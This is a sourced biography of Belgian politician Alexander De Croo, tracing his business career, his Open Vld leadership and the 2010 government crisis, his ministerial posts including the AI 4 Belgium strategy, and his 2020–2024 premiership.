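# Alexander De Croo: a professional biography

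## Business career and leadership of Open Vld, 1998–2012

Alexander De Croo, born in Vilvoorde in 1975, is a Belgian liberal politician and former management consultant. He has headed the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) as Administrator since December 2025. He was prime minister of Belgium from October 2020 to February 2025. For the eight years before that he was deputy prime minister, with portfolios that included pensions, development cooperation, the digital agenda and finance. From December 2009 to October 2012 he led Open Vld, the Dutch-speaking liberal party, which renamed itself Anders in January 2026.

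### Belgian politics in outline

Belgium has no national parties. Dutch-speaking parties compete in Flanders, in the north, and French-speaking parties in Wallonia, in the south. The two groups compete with each other only in and around Brussels (Fondation Robert Schuman, *Parliamentary Elections in Belgium*, 2010). Most political families therefore have one party for each language. Open Vld's French-speaking liberal counterpart is the MR, and the socialists, Christian Democrats and greens are split in the same way.

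This splits the vote among many parties. In the election of June 2010 the largest party won 27 of the 150 seats in the Chamber of Representatives, the lower house, and even the three largest together fell short of the 76 needed for a majority. Federal governments therefore consist of four or more parties, drawn from both language groups. Each coalition party normally has a deputy prime minister, who speaks for it in the inner cabinet and also runs a department. The Belgian government's *Biography* of De Croo from his years as a minister openly links the post to his party, calling him "Deputy Prime Minister for Open VLD".

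De Croo forced the government to resign, and the wait for a new one was the longest of his career. A government that resigns stays on as a caretaker, handling only current business, until its successor takes the oath. This can take a long time because forming a new government requires a bargain between parties that never face the same voters.

### Consultancy and Darts-ip

De Croo graduated in business engineering from the Vrije Universiteit Brussel in 1998 and joined Boston Consulting Group in 1999. He became a project leader there, and in 2004 he completed an MBA at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management. According to the Belgian government's *Biography* of him as prime minister, he worked as a consultant from 1999 to 2006, the year he started a company, Darts-ip.

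Darts-ip, which both official biographies describe as an intellectual property consultancy, sold something closer to a legal search engine. Lawyers in trademark and patent disputes want to know how courts have ruled in similar cases, but rulings from around the world were often not indexed for that purpose or available in digital form. Darts-ip collected these rulings, and its legal experts used machine-learning software to help extract the key facts from each one so that customers could search and compare them. By December 2019 the database held nearly 5 million cases on trademarks, patents, copyright, designs, domain names and unfair competition, according to Clarivate (2019), the data company that announced its purchase of Darts-ip that month.

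De Croo's part in founding Darts-ip is less clear than the official account suggests. Companyweb's *Information about Darts-Ip*, a page of company data, gives 6 December 2006 as the date of establishment, which fits the biographies. But LCII's *EVRARD Jean-Jo*, a lecturer's profile, presents the intellectual property lawyer Jean-Jo Evrard as founder and manager of Darts-ip, and mentions a 2004 award he received for creating it. The database may have existed before the company, which would explain the dates but not who deserves the credit. It is therefore safer to call De Croo a founder of Darts-ip than the founder.

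Evrard van Zuylen, the managing director, wrote shortly before the sale that the business had grown from a handful of people to 300 in 13 years (van Zuylen (2019), in *Darts-ip*). Most of that growth came after De Croo had entered politics. The Belgian company still exists under Clarivate's ownership, with turnover of about €10.7 million in 2024 but only about five full-time staff. It is unclear when De Croo's own role ended. The official biographies give 2009 as the end of his years in business but no date for his departure from the firm, and Clarivate did not mention him when it announced the purchase.

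### The leadership election of 2009

De Croo first stood for office in the 2009 European election, with the backing of Guy Verhofstadt, a former prime minister and then Open Vld's best-known figure. He received more than 47,000 votes but did not win a seat. In the Flemish regional election that June, the party took 14.8% of the vote, its worst result ever. Verhofstadt was serving as interim leader until the members could choose a permanent one.

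On 26 October De Croo entered the race, with Vincent Van Quickenborne, a federal minister, and Patricia Ceysens as running mates. His opponents were Marino Keulen, a former minister in the Flemish regional government, and Gwendolyn Rutten. De Croo beat Keulen in a second round on 12 December by 11,676 votes to 9,614.

De Croo won clearly, but his official biography's word, "convincingly", is stronger than the figures support. He took about 55% of the votes cast for the two men, a lead of 2,062. More than two in five of the members who voted in that round chose his opponent, who had ministerial experience, while De Croo was 34 and had none. Rutten won the same post by a wider margin three years later, with a little over 59%. VRT NWS's *Can Gwendolyn Rutten lift Flemish liberals out of the doldrums?* gives the count as 12,101 votes to 8,264 for Egbert Lachaert.

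De Croo's father, Herman De Croo, had been a minister many times, speaker of the Chamber and chairman of the same party. *Belgium's new Prime Minister*, a 2020 profile in The Brussels Times, recalled that the son had suffered from the association and had struggled against the idea that he was merely a "son of". The newspaper judged that the party presidency gave him some independence, and that his major achievement in the post was the decision he took four months into it.

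### Brussels-Halle-Vilvoorde and the fall of the Leterme government

That decision concerned Brussels-Halle-Vilvoorde, an electoral district that joined officially bilingual Brussels to some twenty surrounding towns in Dutch-speaking Flanders and elected 22 of the Chamber's 150 members. French speakers in those towns could vote for French-speaking candidates from Brussels, a right that French speakers elsewhere in Flanders did not have. Wielaard (2010) reported in *Feuding fells another Belgian government* that Dutch-speaking politicians had long complained that this let Brussels parties collect votes on Flemish territory. In 2003 the Constitutional Court found the arrangement unlawful and asked for a remedy before the next general election, but there was still none when that election came in 2007.

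Flemish parties wanted to split the district into Brussels and Halle-Vilvoorde. In return, French-speaking parties wanted the 65,000 people in the municipalities closest to Brussels to keep their special voting rights, and French speakers to have the right to run their own schools and libraries in Flanders. The Dutch-speaking parties refused. The outcome mattered little to most voters' daily lives, and Eurofound's *Social partners call for stability amid political crisis* (2010) described the dispute as "symbolic". But it involved the principle behind Belgium's federal structure, that each region has its own language and borders.

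Yves Leterme, a Flemish Christian Democrat, had become prime minister for the second time in November 2009, leading a coalition of five parties. Two were Dutch-speaking (his own CD&V and Open Vld) and three were French-speaking (liberals, socialists and Christian Democrats). Jean-Luc Dehaene, a former prime minister, had the job of drafting a compromise and presented his proposals after the Easter break.

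*Alexander De Who?*, a portrait by zoedeyork published on the Cafébabel website on 26 April, gives the fullest account of the next few days. The parties received Dehaene's proposals on Tuesday. De Croo said that he wanted a solution by Thursday, 22 April, when the Chamber met in plenary session. By Wednesday afternoon the negotiators had a statement of intent, and every party except Open Vld said it was satisfied. Open Vld's members met at half past nine on Thursday morning. At 11.31 Van Quickenborne posted "alea jacta est" ("the die is cast") on Twitter, and a few minutes later De Croo announced that the party was withdrawing its confidence in the government.

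De Croo gave the missed deadline as the reason. DW's *Belgian turmoil* (2010) quoted him the same day as saying that there was no negotiated solution "and therefore Open VLD no longer has confidence in the government". Leterme could formally have continued with the four remaining parties, which held 76 seats, but a majority of one was too small to govern with. The Flemish socialists could have replaced Open VLD, but their leader, Caroline Gennez, refused, comparing the coalition to a car damaged beyond repair. Leterme offered his resignation that afternoon.

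King Albert II did not accept the resignation straight away. Belgium was due to take over the rotating presidency of the European Union on 1 July, and the palace warned of harm to the country's position in Europe. Meanwhile, Flemish parties in the Chamber tried to use their majority to force a vote on splitting the district, which French-speaking parties would have treated as an attack, but no vote took place.

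By Friday De Croo had softened a little. Trend's *Belgian government on hold as crisis talks could last till Thursday* reported him saying that an agreement was needed by 6 May, and that "we can re-evaluate the situation" if those who had broken his party's confidence tried to restore it. The king asked the finance minister, Didier Reynders of the French-speaking liberals, to resolve the crisis. DW's *Belgian government adieu* (2010) reported that Reynders gave up after three days and that the king accepted the resignation on 26 April.

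### The case for and against the exit

De Croo spoke of a "breach of confidence" and argued that early elections would let citizens have their say. His supporters considered the move courageous. They believed French-speaking parties had repeatedly let deadlines pass in the hope of winning more concessions, and that someone had to end the delays. De Croo had also given some warning before he became leader, when he told the French-speaking broadcaster RTBF that Flemish opinion would continue to harden if the district was not split.

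Elio Di Rupo, leader of the French-speaking socialists, called it scandalous to open an institutional crisis during an economic one. Joëlle Milquet, deputy prime minister for the French-speaking Christian Democrats, saw no "sense of general interest" in Open Vld's conduct. According to the Fondation Robert Schuman, many critics and political analysts suspected that the party, which was falling in the polls, hoped to recover by taking a harder Flemish line. *Belgium* (Rihoux, Dumont and colleagues, 2011), a political science yearbook article, also describes heavy attacks within the party from the Verhofstadt generation, which was keener on holding office and less drawn to the Flemish cause.

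A more awkward objection concerned timing. De York pointed out in *Open VLD steps out and the Belgian government catches a cold* that De Croo said he was leaving to get the district settled, yet leaving would probably lead to an election and delay the matter until the summer at the earliest. The delay turned out to be much longer. It is unclear whether the talks would have produced a deal had he stayed, since a statement of intent is not an agreement, and seven years of failure since the court's ruling gave him some grounds for impatience.

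### The June 2010 election and the long formation

Parliament dissolved on 6 May and Belgians voted on 13 June, with the district still intact. Leterme himself called the elections legal but unconstitutional. Many Flemish mayors around Brussels refused to organise the vote, so the provincial governor had to do it.

The exit did not save Open Vld's vote, if that was its aim. The results below are from Rihoux and colleagues. The percentages look low because they are shares of the whole Belgian vote, and the party stands only among Dutch speakers.

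| Open Vld, 13 June 2010 | Votes | Share | Change since 2007 | Seats | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber | 563,873 | 8.6% | −3.2 points | 13 of 150 | −5 |
| Senate (directly elected seats) | 533,124 | 8.2% | −4.2 points | 4 of 40 | −1 |

Voters who wanted a tougher Flemish line went to the N-VA, Bart De Wever's Flemish nationalist party, which became the largest in the country. This suggests that a liberal party had little to gain by competing with nationalists on their own issue. It does not disprove the charge of calculation, since the calculation may have been wrong.

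Open Vld lost five seats in the Chamber, but De Croo's personal result was much better. He stood for the Senate, the upper house, where voters could mark individual names on a list, and received more than 301,000 votes, the third-highest score among Dutch-speaking candidates. Over half of those who voted for the Open Vld list chose him by name. Six months after winning the party leadership as the candidate without a track record, he was one of the best-known politicians in Flanders.

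De Croo took the defeat as a reason to go into opposition and rebuild. In his first New Year's speech as leader, he had said that Open Vld should again be "the ideas party of Flanders", and time out of power would have given it room to become one. The other parties seemed willing to govern without it. That summer the king asked Di Rupo to prepare a coalition, and Di Rupo tried to assemble seven parties, none of them liberal. He gave up on 3 September, with the division of Brussels-Halle-Vilvoorde and the funding of the Brussels region still unresolved. Two mediators followed, and then De Wever, who made a written proposal on 17 October that the French-speaking parties rejected at once. Another mediator took over and was still at work when the year ended.

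Open Vld did not go into opposition, because no successor was in sight and Leterme's resigned cabinet stayed on with its Open Vld ministers. The cabinet ran Belgium's EU presidency in the second half of 2010. Under pressure from trade unions, employers and others, it gradually took on decisions that caretaker governments normally leave alone. De Croo led a party that still had ministers in the government it had brought down. Rihoux and colleagues judged that by the end of 2010, with the seven-party talks making no progress, a place for the liberals in the next coalition had become realistic again.

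The parties finally agreed to divide Brussels-Halle-Vilvoorde during their 2011 negotiations, and they presented an agreement on state reform that October. Di Rupo's government replaced Leterme's on 6 December, almost eighteen months after the election. It included Open Vld, with Van Quickenborne as deputy prime minister. De Croo stayed outside the cabinet as party leader and senator until 22 October 2012, when he succeeded Van Quickenborne, who left to become mayor of Kortrijk.

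## Deputy prime minister, 2012–2020

De Croo succeeded Van Quickenborne as deputy prime minister for Open Vld and minister of pensions in Elio Di Rupo's government. He remained a deputy prime minister under Charles Michel and Sophie Wilmès, but his departments changed.

| Portfolio | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Pensions | 22 October 2012 | 11 October 2014 |
| Digital agenda, telecoms and post | 11 October 2014 | 9 December 2018 |
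| Development cooperation | 11 October 2014 | 1 October 2020 |
| Finance | 9 December 2018 | 1 October 2020 |

Official pages conflict on two of these dates. De Croo's biographies on Belgian government websites put his first oath on 20 November 2012, but the parliamentary record points to October. According to the Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Wijziging binnen de regering* (2012) ("Change within the government"), the prime minister wrote to the Chamber on 18 October, enclosing a royal decree of that day on a resignation and an appointment in the government. The notice contains no names, but it fits a handover on 22 October much better than one a month later. The biographies have the same publisher and much of the same wording, so the second probably repeats the first one's mistake.

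The other disagreement is about when De Croo gave up the digital portfolio. He did so in December 2018, though the UNDP's page on him gives 2020 and his biography as prime minister gives 2019. Brussels Express' *Prime Minister Michel assigns the ministries vacated by the N-VA party* (2018) lists the digital agenda, telecoms and post among the responsibilities he passed to his party colleague Philippe De Backer that month.

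### Pensions, 2012–2014

The Belgian government credits De Croo with the country's first package of pension reforms for many years, but neither official biography names any of the measures. The later biography says he "carried out" the package, while the earlier one says he "completed" it, which could mean that Van Quickenborne had begun the work.

De Croo also helped to set up the Pension Reform Commission 2020–2040 to prepare longer-term proposals. Michel's government later based its pension reforms on these proposals, but by then De Croo had left the department and Daniel Bacquelaine was the minister in charge.

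In February 2014 De Croo went on a study visit to Sweden and afterwards called the country an example for Belgium, which he thought needed far-reaching reform. Sweden had linked the pension age to life expectancy and lowered its statutory pensions. Under such a link, people who live longer also work longer, so those still paying contributions do not bear the whole cost of longer lives. De Witte, in *Waarom langer werken voor minder pensioen?* ("Why work longer for less pension?"), objected that Sweden had simply moved the burden of financing pensions onto older people. In an article for the World Economic Forum that August, quoted in his earlier Belgian government biography, De Croo called an ageing population "a blessing, not a burden".

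### Digital Belgium

When Michel's government was sworn in on 11 October 2014, De Croo became minister for development cooperation, the digital agenda, telecoms and post, according to news.belgium.be's *Eedaflegging van de nieuwe federale regering* (2014). He later admitted that nobody had planned the combination and credited it to "mere chance".

His main digital initiative was Digital Belgium, an action plan he presented in April 2015. He drew it up with the "Digital Minds for Belgium", a group of about twenty professionals from the digital sector. According to the FPS Economy, the federal economy ministry, the federal and regional authorities had together adopted an earlier plan, the Digital Agenda for Belgium, in November 2013.

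De Croo's plan had five priorities: the digital economy, digital infrastructure, skills and jobs, trust and security, and digital government. Each came with three to six projects. It also had three targets for 2020, set out in the Belgian government's *Action plan Digital Belgium goes for growth and jobs*:

- a place among the three most digitally advanced countries in the EU
- at least 1,000 new start-ups in the digital sector
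- 50,000 new jobs across the whole economy

The first target is the easiest to check because the economy ministry tied it to the Digital Economy and Society Index, the European Commission's yearly ranking of member states. Belgium missed the target. It ranked fifth in 2016 and sixth in 2017, according to the Commission's *Europe's Digital Progress Report 2017* (2017). Computable, an IT trade publication, reported that Belgium ranked ninth of 28 in 2020, and a chart of the Commission's data in White & Case's *Digital economy and society Index, 2020* (2020) shows the same position.

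Belgium's score rose from 0.58 to 0.61 between the 2016 and 2017 editions, but the EU average rose by just as much, from 0.49 to 0.52. Because its target was a rank, Belgium had to improve faster than the countries ahead of it. The Commission's breakdown for those two years shows where Belgium stood.

| Area | Rank, 2016 | Rank, 2017 | Belgian score, 2017 | EU average, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
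| Connectivity | 2 | 3 | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Human capital (skills) | 11 | 11 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Use of the internet | 12 | 11 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Digital technology in business | 5 | 5 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Digital public services | 13 | 13 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| **Overall** | **5** | **6** | **0.61** | **0.52** |

Belgium ranked well overall because of its networks and businesses. In skills and public services, both priorities of the plan, it was barely above average. In early 2017 the federal government announced a digital skills fund of €18 million over three years, but by the 2020 index Belgium had fallen to twelfth on skills. Only 1.9% of its graduates had studied information technology, compared with 3.6% across the EU.

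De Croo's share of the responsibility for this is debatable. He had handed over the portfolio more than a year before the 2020 edition appeared, and a federal digital minister does not run Belgium's schools. The Commission also blamed the country's federal structure for making it hard to build nationwide online public services. But De Croo chose the target himself, knowing the limits that his office and the federal system placed on him.

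It is unclear whether Belgium met either of the other two targets, 1,000 start-ups and 50,000 jobs. Even a full count would not show how many start-ups or jobs resulted from the plan.

### Broadband, open data and platforms

Two of the plan's projects had more specific aims. The EU wanted every European to have access to internet of at least 30 megabits per second by 2020, and half of all households to have at least 100. The Belgian government's *Plan for ultrafast internet in Belgium* went further, aiming for at least half of the country's connections to reach speeds of "up to 1 Gbps", or 1,000 megabits per second, by the same year. It contained 17 measures and relied mainly on encouraging telecoms operators to keep investing. It also promised a framework that would put Belgium "in the lead" on 5G, the next generation of mobile networks.

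In 2016 fast fixed networks reached 99% of Belgian households, and Belgium had the EU's highest share of fast connections among its broadband subscriptions. Mobile internet was weaker, with 68 subscriptions per 100 people against an EU average of 84, and the plan did not fix this. In 2020 Computable reported that Belgium was doing well on very fast fixed networks but had not yet assigned any of the radio spectrum that 5G needs. De Backer had been the minister in charge for about eighteen months by then, so De Croo was not solely responsible for the delay, but Belgium did not gain the lead he had promised.

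De Croo shared the open data initiative with Theo Francken, a state secretary from the N-VA. In July 2015 the cabinet approved their strategy for publishing the federal government's data. *Green light for the Belgian federal Open Data strategy* (Colpaert, 2015), written on behalf of the campaign group Open Knowledge Belgium, describes the strategy, which followed a "comply or explain" rule. Public bodies had to publish datasets and finished documents by default, in machine-readable form and without restrictions on reuse, and justify anything they held back. The strategy also covered state-owned companies such as the railways and the post office.

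Colpaert's organisation was delighted. A year later, the measured effect was modest. Belgium's open data score in the EU index had risen from 34% to 48% of the maximum, but this was still below the average of 59%, and the country remained 21st. A year is a short time to judge a policy that involved changing habits in every department.

De Croo was also wary of early regulation. When the European Commission presented its plans for a single digital market in 2015, he called them a "first cautious step" and complained that they neglected start-ups and skills. According to the Belgian government's *European Commission plans first cautious step toward a Digital Single Market*, he accepted that rules should guarantee fair competition when companies such as Uber and Airbnb enter a traditional market, but thought the Commission was more inclined to regulate platforms than to encourage them. Belgium's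 own rules for the sharing economy, introduced in early 2017, took a similar approach. People who earned up to €5,000 by offering services through registered platforms paid 10% tax, withheld by the platform, instead of the 33% most had previously owed.

### AI 4 Belgium

In March 2019 De Croo, by then finance minister, and De Backer presented a proposed national strategy on artificial intelligence. About forty experts had written it at their request, under the name AI 4 Belgium. They included Pattie Maes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the image recognition specialist Luc Van Gool and the head of the bank Belfius, Marc Raisière, along with employees of Microsoft, Google and IBM, senior civil servants and a member of the digital minister's staff. The experts consulted more than 100 other people. The list of members includes no trade union and no consumer or civil liberties group.

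AI 4 Belgium's *AI-4Belgium*, the strategy itself, has five groups of recommendations:

1. **Education.** Retraining for adults at any age, and coding and algorithmic thinking from primary school, alongside creativity and critical thinking.
2. **Data.** An up-to-date legal framework, ethical principles and an independent platform on which public bodies and companies could share data.
3. **Business.** A national AI hub, a free online course for 1% of the population, and money for small companies to experiment.
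4. **Research and innovation.** "Sandboxes", or test projects with temporarily looser legal constraints, as well as new degrees, easier visas for specialists and an investment fund.
5. **Public services.** A fund for AI experiments in government, procurement rules that allow for trial and error, and a chief digital officer to coordinate them.

The experts wanted Belgium to invest at least €80 million a year, or at least €1 billion by 2030. They based the figure on a comparison of spending per inhabitant with Finland, France and Germany. Twelve years at €80 million comes to €960 million, so the €1 billion total is either rounded or assumes that the annual budget grows.

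De Croo and De Backer signed the preface. They describe progress as a need "as old as the world", shared by students, workers, pensioners and company directors. They call technology one of the keys to social progress and say AI is now its main engine. In their view, AI could help to predict illness, save energy, cut the cost of products and make boring jobs more interesting. Above all, it would free up time for family, creativity and the pursuit of happiness.

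The second half of the preface is about the risk of falling behind. The ministers write that Belgium had been a pioneer in AI for decades, but that other countries were already investing heavily and Belgium's future was "inevitably" digital. They present AI as something to seize before others do, which leaves little room to ask which uses of it Belgians might not want. Delay is the only risk they mention, and they do not discuss privacy, discrimination or job losses.

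The experts described the risks more specifically. They warned that AI trained on records of human behaviour can reinforce human prejudice, and cited a system that had labelled black people as gorillas and a recruitment tool that had favoured men for technical jobs. They also described a feedback loop in predictive policing. If police patrol an area more because of its crime record, they find more minor offences there while the same offences go unnoticed elsewhere, so the record seems to justify the patrols. The experts proposed a Belgian ethics committee, openness from companies and public bodies about their AI policies, and a role for civil society in designing algorithms that strongly affect public life.

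The contrast was only partial, since the experts also wanted Belgium to move fast and valued public trust partly because innovation "has no chance" without it. They advised caution about legislation, arguing that AI had too many different uses for one general set of rules and that each sector's regulators should deal with it. Where new rules were necessary, they preferred European to purely Belgian ones. The EU later adopted a general law, the AI Act.

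De Croo's statement at the launch was in the spirit of the preface. "Unknown is unloved", he said in AI 4 Belgium's press release, *With Artificial Intelligence, we can improve our lives*, and warned that Belgium could lose a lot of prosperity through ignorance about AI. The press release also acknowledged that Belgians were right to ask questions about privacy and their jobs. A survey for the economy ministry had found that 70% of Belgians thought AI could improve the quality of life, although almost half did not know what the term meant.

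De Croo also cited an estimate by Agoria, the technology industry's federation, that digitisation and AI could create 860,000 jobs by 2030. The strategy also includes Agoria's estimate that 235,000 jobs would be replaced and at least 300,000 workers would need substantial retraining. De Croo left out these figures, which made the case for AI sound easier than the experts had made it.

Little followed at first. The ministers belonged to a minority government with an election two months away, and the preface left the recommendations to the next government to carry out. By February 2020 the coalition had grown to more than 500 members, according to the European Commission's *National strategies on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). But Belgium still had no national strategy, and the federal economy ministry had hired a consultant to draft one by mid-2020. The Flemish government had meanwhile started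 its own AI plan, with an additional €32 million a year.

### Development cooperation, 2014–2020

De Croo brought his digital interests into development policy. He instructed his administration to include digital tools or data in all its development work, and in 2015 he and 14 other EU ministers asked the European Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief to do something similar. He made the case most fully in February 2016, at the Brussels launch of a World Bank report on technology and development.

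In that speech, published in *Digital Dividends* (De Croo, 2016), he pointed to M-Pesa, which let millions of Kenyans without a bank account make payments by phone, and to a Belgian company that used mobile phone data to predict the spread of epidemics. He accepted the World Bank's finding that the gains from digital technology had so far gone mostly to people already better off, but he did not think this was a reason to keep the technology from poor countries.

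De Croo was also more cautious in the speech than in the AI preface three years later. He called the fear that robots would take people's jobs "a valid concern", and said laws to protect privacy and security were more pertinent than ever. He responded to the fear about jobs with the example of a country with one doctor for every 10,000 people, where a diagnostic tool on a smartphone does not replace the doctor, but lets the doctor spend more time on difficult cases. This works well where doctors are scarce, but is less reassuring for an office worker in Belgium, where jobs may be scarce.

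Belgium had committed at least half of its official aid to the least developed countries and fragile states, which meant working with governments that might turn on their own people. After violent unrest began in Burundi in 2015, Belgium became the first country to suspend official development aid there. Suspending aid puts pressure on a government but can also hurt the people who depend on the money, a trade-off that is hard to avoid in fragile states. De Croo made longer commitments elsewhere, including a 2017 pledge of €25 million up to 2025 towards eradicating sleeping sickness, a parasitic disease found in Africa.

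Women's rights were the other theme of his time in the department. In 2017 President Donald Trump restored the Mexico City Policy, which withholds US funding from foreign organisations that provide or promote abortion. De Croo co-founded the international movement She Decides in response. In December 2018 he appeared on stage in Johannesburg at the closing concert of #SheIsEqual, a women's rights campaign that attracted €780 million in commitments.

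He also published a book on the subject in 2018, *De eeuw van de vrouw* (*The Age of Women*). In it he argues that governments should actively pursue equal rights for women and men rather than wait for equality to arrive. His 2020 government had as many women as men among its ministers.

### Finance, 2018–2020

De Croo became finance minister because the N-VA left the governing coalition in December 2018. The party opposed the UN's Global Compact for Migration, which governments were about to adopt in Marrakesh, and withdrew when Michel decided to support it. Michel divided the vacant ministries among the remaining parties, and De Croo replaced the N-VA's Johan Van Overtveldt while remaining minister for development cooperation.

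From then on he served in minority governments, first under Michel and then under Wilmès, which needed votes from outside the government to pass laws. This continued until the autumn of 2020 because the election of May 2019 did not produce a new coalition until then.

After the pandemic reached Belgium, De Croo, as finance minister, oversaw the Wilmès government's financial support for households and businesses and a deal to rescue Brussels Airlines. His official biography also credits him with setting out a framework for a major European recovery package "together with the Eurogroup", the regular meeting of the euro area's finance ministers, where he was one of 19 national ministers. The support at home was also the work of the whole cabinet, but overseeing it made him one of the government's most visible members during the crisis.

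## Prime minister of a seven-party coalition, 2020–2024

De Croo took office as prime minister on 1 October 2020, 494 days after the election of 26 May 2019. Bock (2020), in *Belgium's new government*, counted a Belgian record of 653 days of temporary arrangements, starting from the resignation of Michel's government in December 2018. The previous record, 589 days, dated from the crisis that De Croo had set off in April 2010.

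### How the coalition came about

The N-VA and the far-right Vlaams Belang were the two largest parties in Flanders after the 2019 election, while Wallonia had voted mainly for the left. Before the vote, the PS, the French-speaking socialist party, had ruled out governing with the N-VA. CD&V and Open Vld were reluctant to join a federal government without the N-VA, so few majorities were possible.

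The pandemic forced the parties to act. In March 2020 Wilmès's minority government received full powers to deal with it, and she promised to ask for a new vote of confidence within six months. That summer De Wever and Paul Magnette, the leader of the PS, tried one last time to bring their two parties together in a coalition. They wanted only one liberal party in it, but Open Vld would not join without the MR, and they gave up in August. Egbert Lachaert, Open Vld's new leader, then started building a majority without the N-VA.

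Much of the bargaining was therefore over when King Philippe appointed De Croo and Magnette joint formateurs on 23 September. A formateur negotiates the government's programme and the division of posts, and usually becomes prime minister. Appointing two left open which of them would get the job, and Rihoux and colleagues describe hard negotiations over the choice. The parties reached agreement early on 30 September, one day before Wilmès's extended deadline.

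The coalition was nicknamed Vivaldi, after the composer of *The Four Seasons*, because it brought together four political families. The cabinet figures below include the prime minister and the secretaries of state (junior ministers).

| Party | Language | Family | Seats in the Chamber | Cabinet members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PS | French | Socialist | 19 | 4 |
| MR | French | Liberal | 14 | 3 |
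| Ecolo | French | Green | 13 | 3 |
| CD&V | Dutch | Christian Democrat | 12 | 3 |
| Open Vld | Dutch | Liberal | 12 | 3 |
| sp.a (Vooruit from 2021) | Dutch | Socialist | 9 | 2 |
| Groen | Dutch | Green | 8 | 2 |
| **Total** | | | **87 of 150** | **20** |

Open Vld got the premiership despite having seven fewer seats than the PS, mainly because of language. The coalition's four Dutch-speaking parties together had 41 seats, while the N-VA and Vlaams Belang had 42 in opposition. Delwit (2020) thought this all but ruled out a French-speaking prime minister, in *De stempel van PS en Ecolo* ("The stamp of PS and Ecolo"). NDTV's *Belgium Gets New Prime Minister After 493 Days* also explained the choice as a counterweight to a mainly French-speaking parliamentary base.

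The post could also have gone to someone from CD&V, another Flemish party with just as many seats as De Croo's. But CD&V had been the hardest party to persuade to join the coalition, and the MR, which wanted Wilmès to stay on, could more easily accept a fellow liberal. Magnette joked at the closing press conference that they had "flipped a coin".

The Chamber approved the new government on 3 October by 87 votes to 54. Its programme, set out in *Rapport des formateurs* (Magnette and De Croo, 2020), promised a prosperous, united and sustainable Belgium. Delwit found the text full of intentions and most striking for what it left out, so the parties would have to negotiate much of the programme while governing. The seven parties probably could not have reached agreement within a week otherwise, and the coalition dealt with the consequences for the rest of the term.

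### The second wave and the vaccines

COVID-19 infections were climbing when De Croo took over. His government first limited social contacts and required cafés and restaurants to close at 11 p.m. On 19 October it shut them altogether, imposed a curfew from midnight to 5 a.m., and allowed each person one close contact outside the household. A new lockdown followed at the start of November. Non-essential shops reopened in early December, but the other restrictions stayed in place over Christmas and New Year's Eve.

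Wilmès had relied mostly on the National Security Council, a cabinet-level body that regional ministers could join. De Croo also gave more weight to the Concertation Committee, in which the federal government and the governments of the regions and language communities settle their disputes. The regions ran much of the response, so there was a good case for giving them a full part in the decisions. Policy still differed between them, however, and at the end of October the curfew started at 10 p.m. in Wallonia and Brussels and at midnight in Flanders. Rihoux and colleagues report frequent tensions and contradictory messages throughout the year.

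The measures also had a weak legal basis. They relied largely on ministerial decrees, and in March 2021 a Brussels court ordered the state to find a proper basis for them or withdraw them. The state won on appeal, but parliament still passed a pandemic law that summer. According to Belga News Agency's *Five years after the first jab*, the law gave emergency measures a clearer legal basis.

Belgium gave its first Covid-19 vaccination on 28 December 2020. The federal government obtained the doses through the EU's joint purchases, and the regions organised the vaccination centres. By the autumn of 2021 more than four in five adults were fully vaccinated, although the rate was much lower in Brussels than in Flanders.

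The fullest assessment came from the OECD, whose *Concerted action enabled Belgium to respond to the COVID-19 crisis* (2023) put Belgian mortality in 2020 at 11.8% above the level of the previous five years, about twice the average rise of 5.8%. The OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, presented the evaluation with De Croo beside him. According to The Brussels Times' *From 'disastrous' to 'resilient'*, Cormann said Belgium had made severe mistakes, especially in the first year, but had also done "a lot of things right". In the evaluation, the OECD praised the rapid increase in hospital beds, the vaccination campaign and the support for businesses.

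De Croo shares responsibility with Wilmès for the bad year as well as credit for the recovery. The 2020 figure covers both waves, and he was finance minister during the first and prime minister during the second. Almost all of the vaccination campaign took place while he was prime minister, but the health minister, Frank Vandenbroucke of the Flemish socialists, and the regional governments carried out most of it.

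### The energy crisis and the two reactors

A 2003 law required Belgium to close its seven nuclear reactors by 2025. The coalition agreement kept that date but allowed two reactors to stay open longer if the electricity supply was at risk. According to Delwit, the greens would measure their time in government by two issues, the closure date and aircraft noise. The MR wanted to keep reactors open, and the coalition argued about it through the winter of 2021–22.

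Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 led the government to decide on 18 March to extend the life of Belgium's two newest nuclear reactors, Doel 4 and Tihange 3, by ten years. Together they supply about 2 gigawatts. The energy minister, Tinne Van der Straeten of Groen, had to help negotiate an extension that her party had campaigned against.

Engie, the French company whose subsidiary runs the reactors, had been preparing to close them and was reluctant to change its plans. It wanted to know what it would owe for nuclear waste, a cost that will last for generations and that nobody can estimate with much confidence. The government and Engie agreed on the main terms in June 2023. The state would own half of a joint company for the two reactors, and Engie would pay €15 billion to hand over its responsibility for the waste.

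The agreement secured part of Belgium's electricity supply for another decade. It also moved a large risk to taxpayers, who will pay the difference if the waste costs more than the €15 billion and the return on it can cover. De Croo's government had little leverage by then because it had announced the extension fifteen months before it had a contract. Other reactors still closed on schedule, Doel 3 in September 2022 and Tihange 2 in January 2023. Critics found the closures hard to understand during an energy crisis.

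Because no reactor could help households soon enough, the government cut value-added tax (VAT) on electricity and then on gas from 21% to 6% in the spring of 2022 and extended a reduced tariff for people on low incomes. In August, with gas prices at record levels, De Croo warned that the next five to ten winters would be difficult. He was also among the leaders who pushed for a European cap on gas prices. EU ministers agreed on a cap of €180 per megawatt-hour that December, but the market price was far below that level by the time the cap took effect.

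### The labour deal

The coalition wanted 80% of people aged 20 to 64 to be in work by 2030, up from about 70% when it took office. The labour deal of 15 February 2022 was one of its main steps toward this target, and parliament turned it into law that autumn.

The best-known part of the deal gave full-time employees the right to ask for a four-day week with the same total hours. Someone on a 38-hour week works four days of nine and a half hours for the same pay. Campaigners elsewhere use the same name for a week with fewer hours. An employer may refuse but has to give reasons in writing. The deal also gave staff in companies with at least 20 employees a right to disconnect outside working hours, and made evening work between 8 p.m. and midnight easier to arrange in online retail.

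The deal suited a coalition of liberals and socialists because it gave employers more flexibility in the evenings and employees more say over their week. Trade unions objected to the long working days, which are hard to combine with school hours or heavy physical work. Few people took up the four-day week in its first year, and the measure could not have raised the employment rate much anyway, because it rearranges the hours of people who already have jobs. The rate had risen to a little over 72% by 2024, still far below the target.

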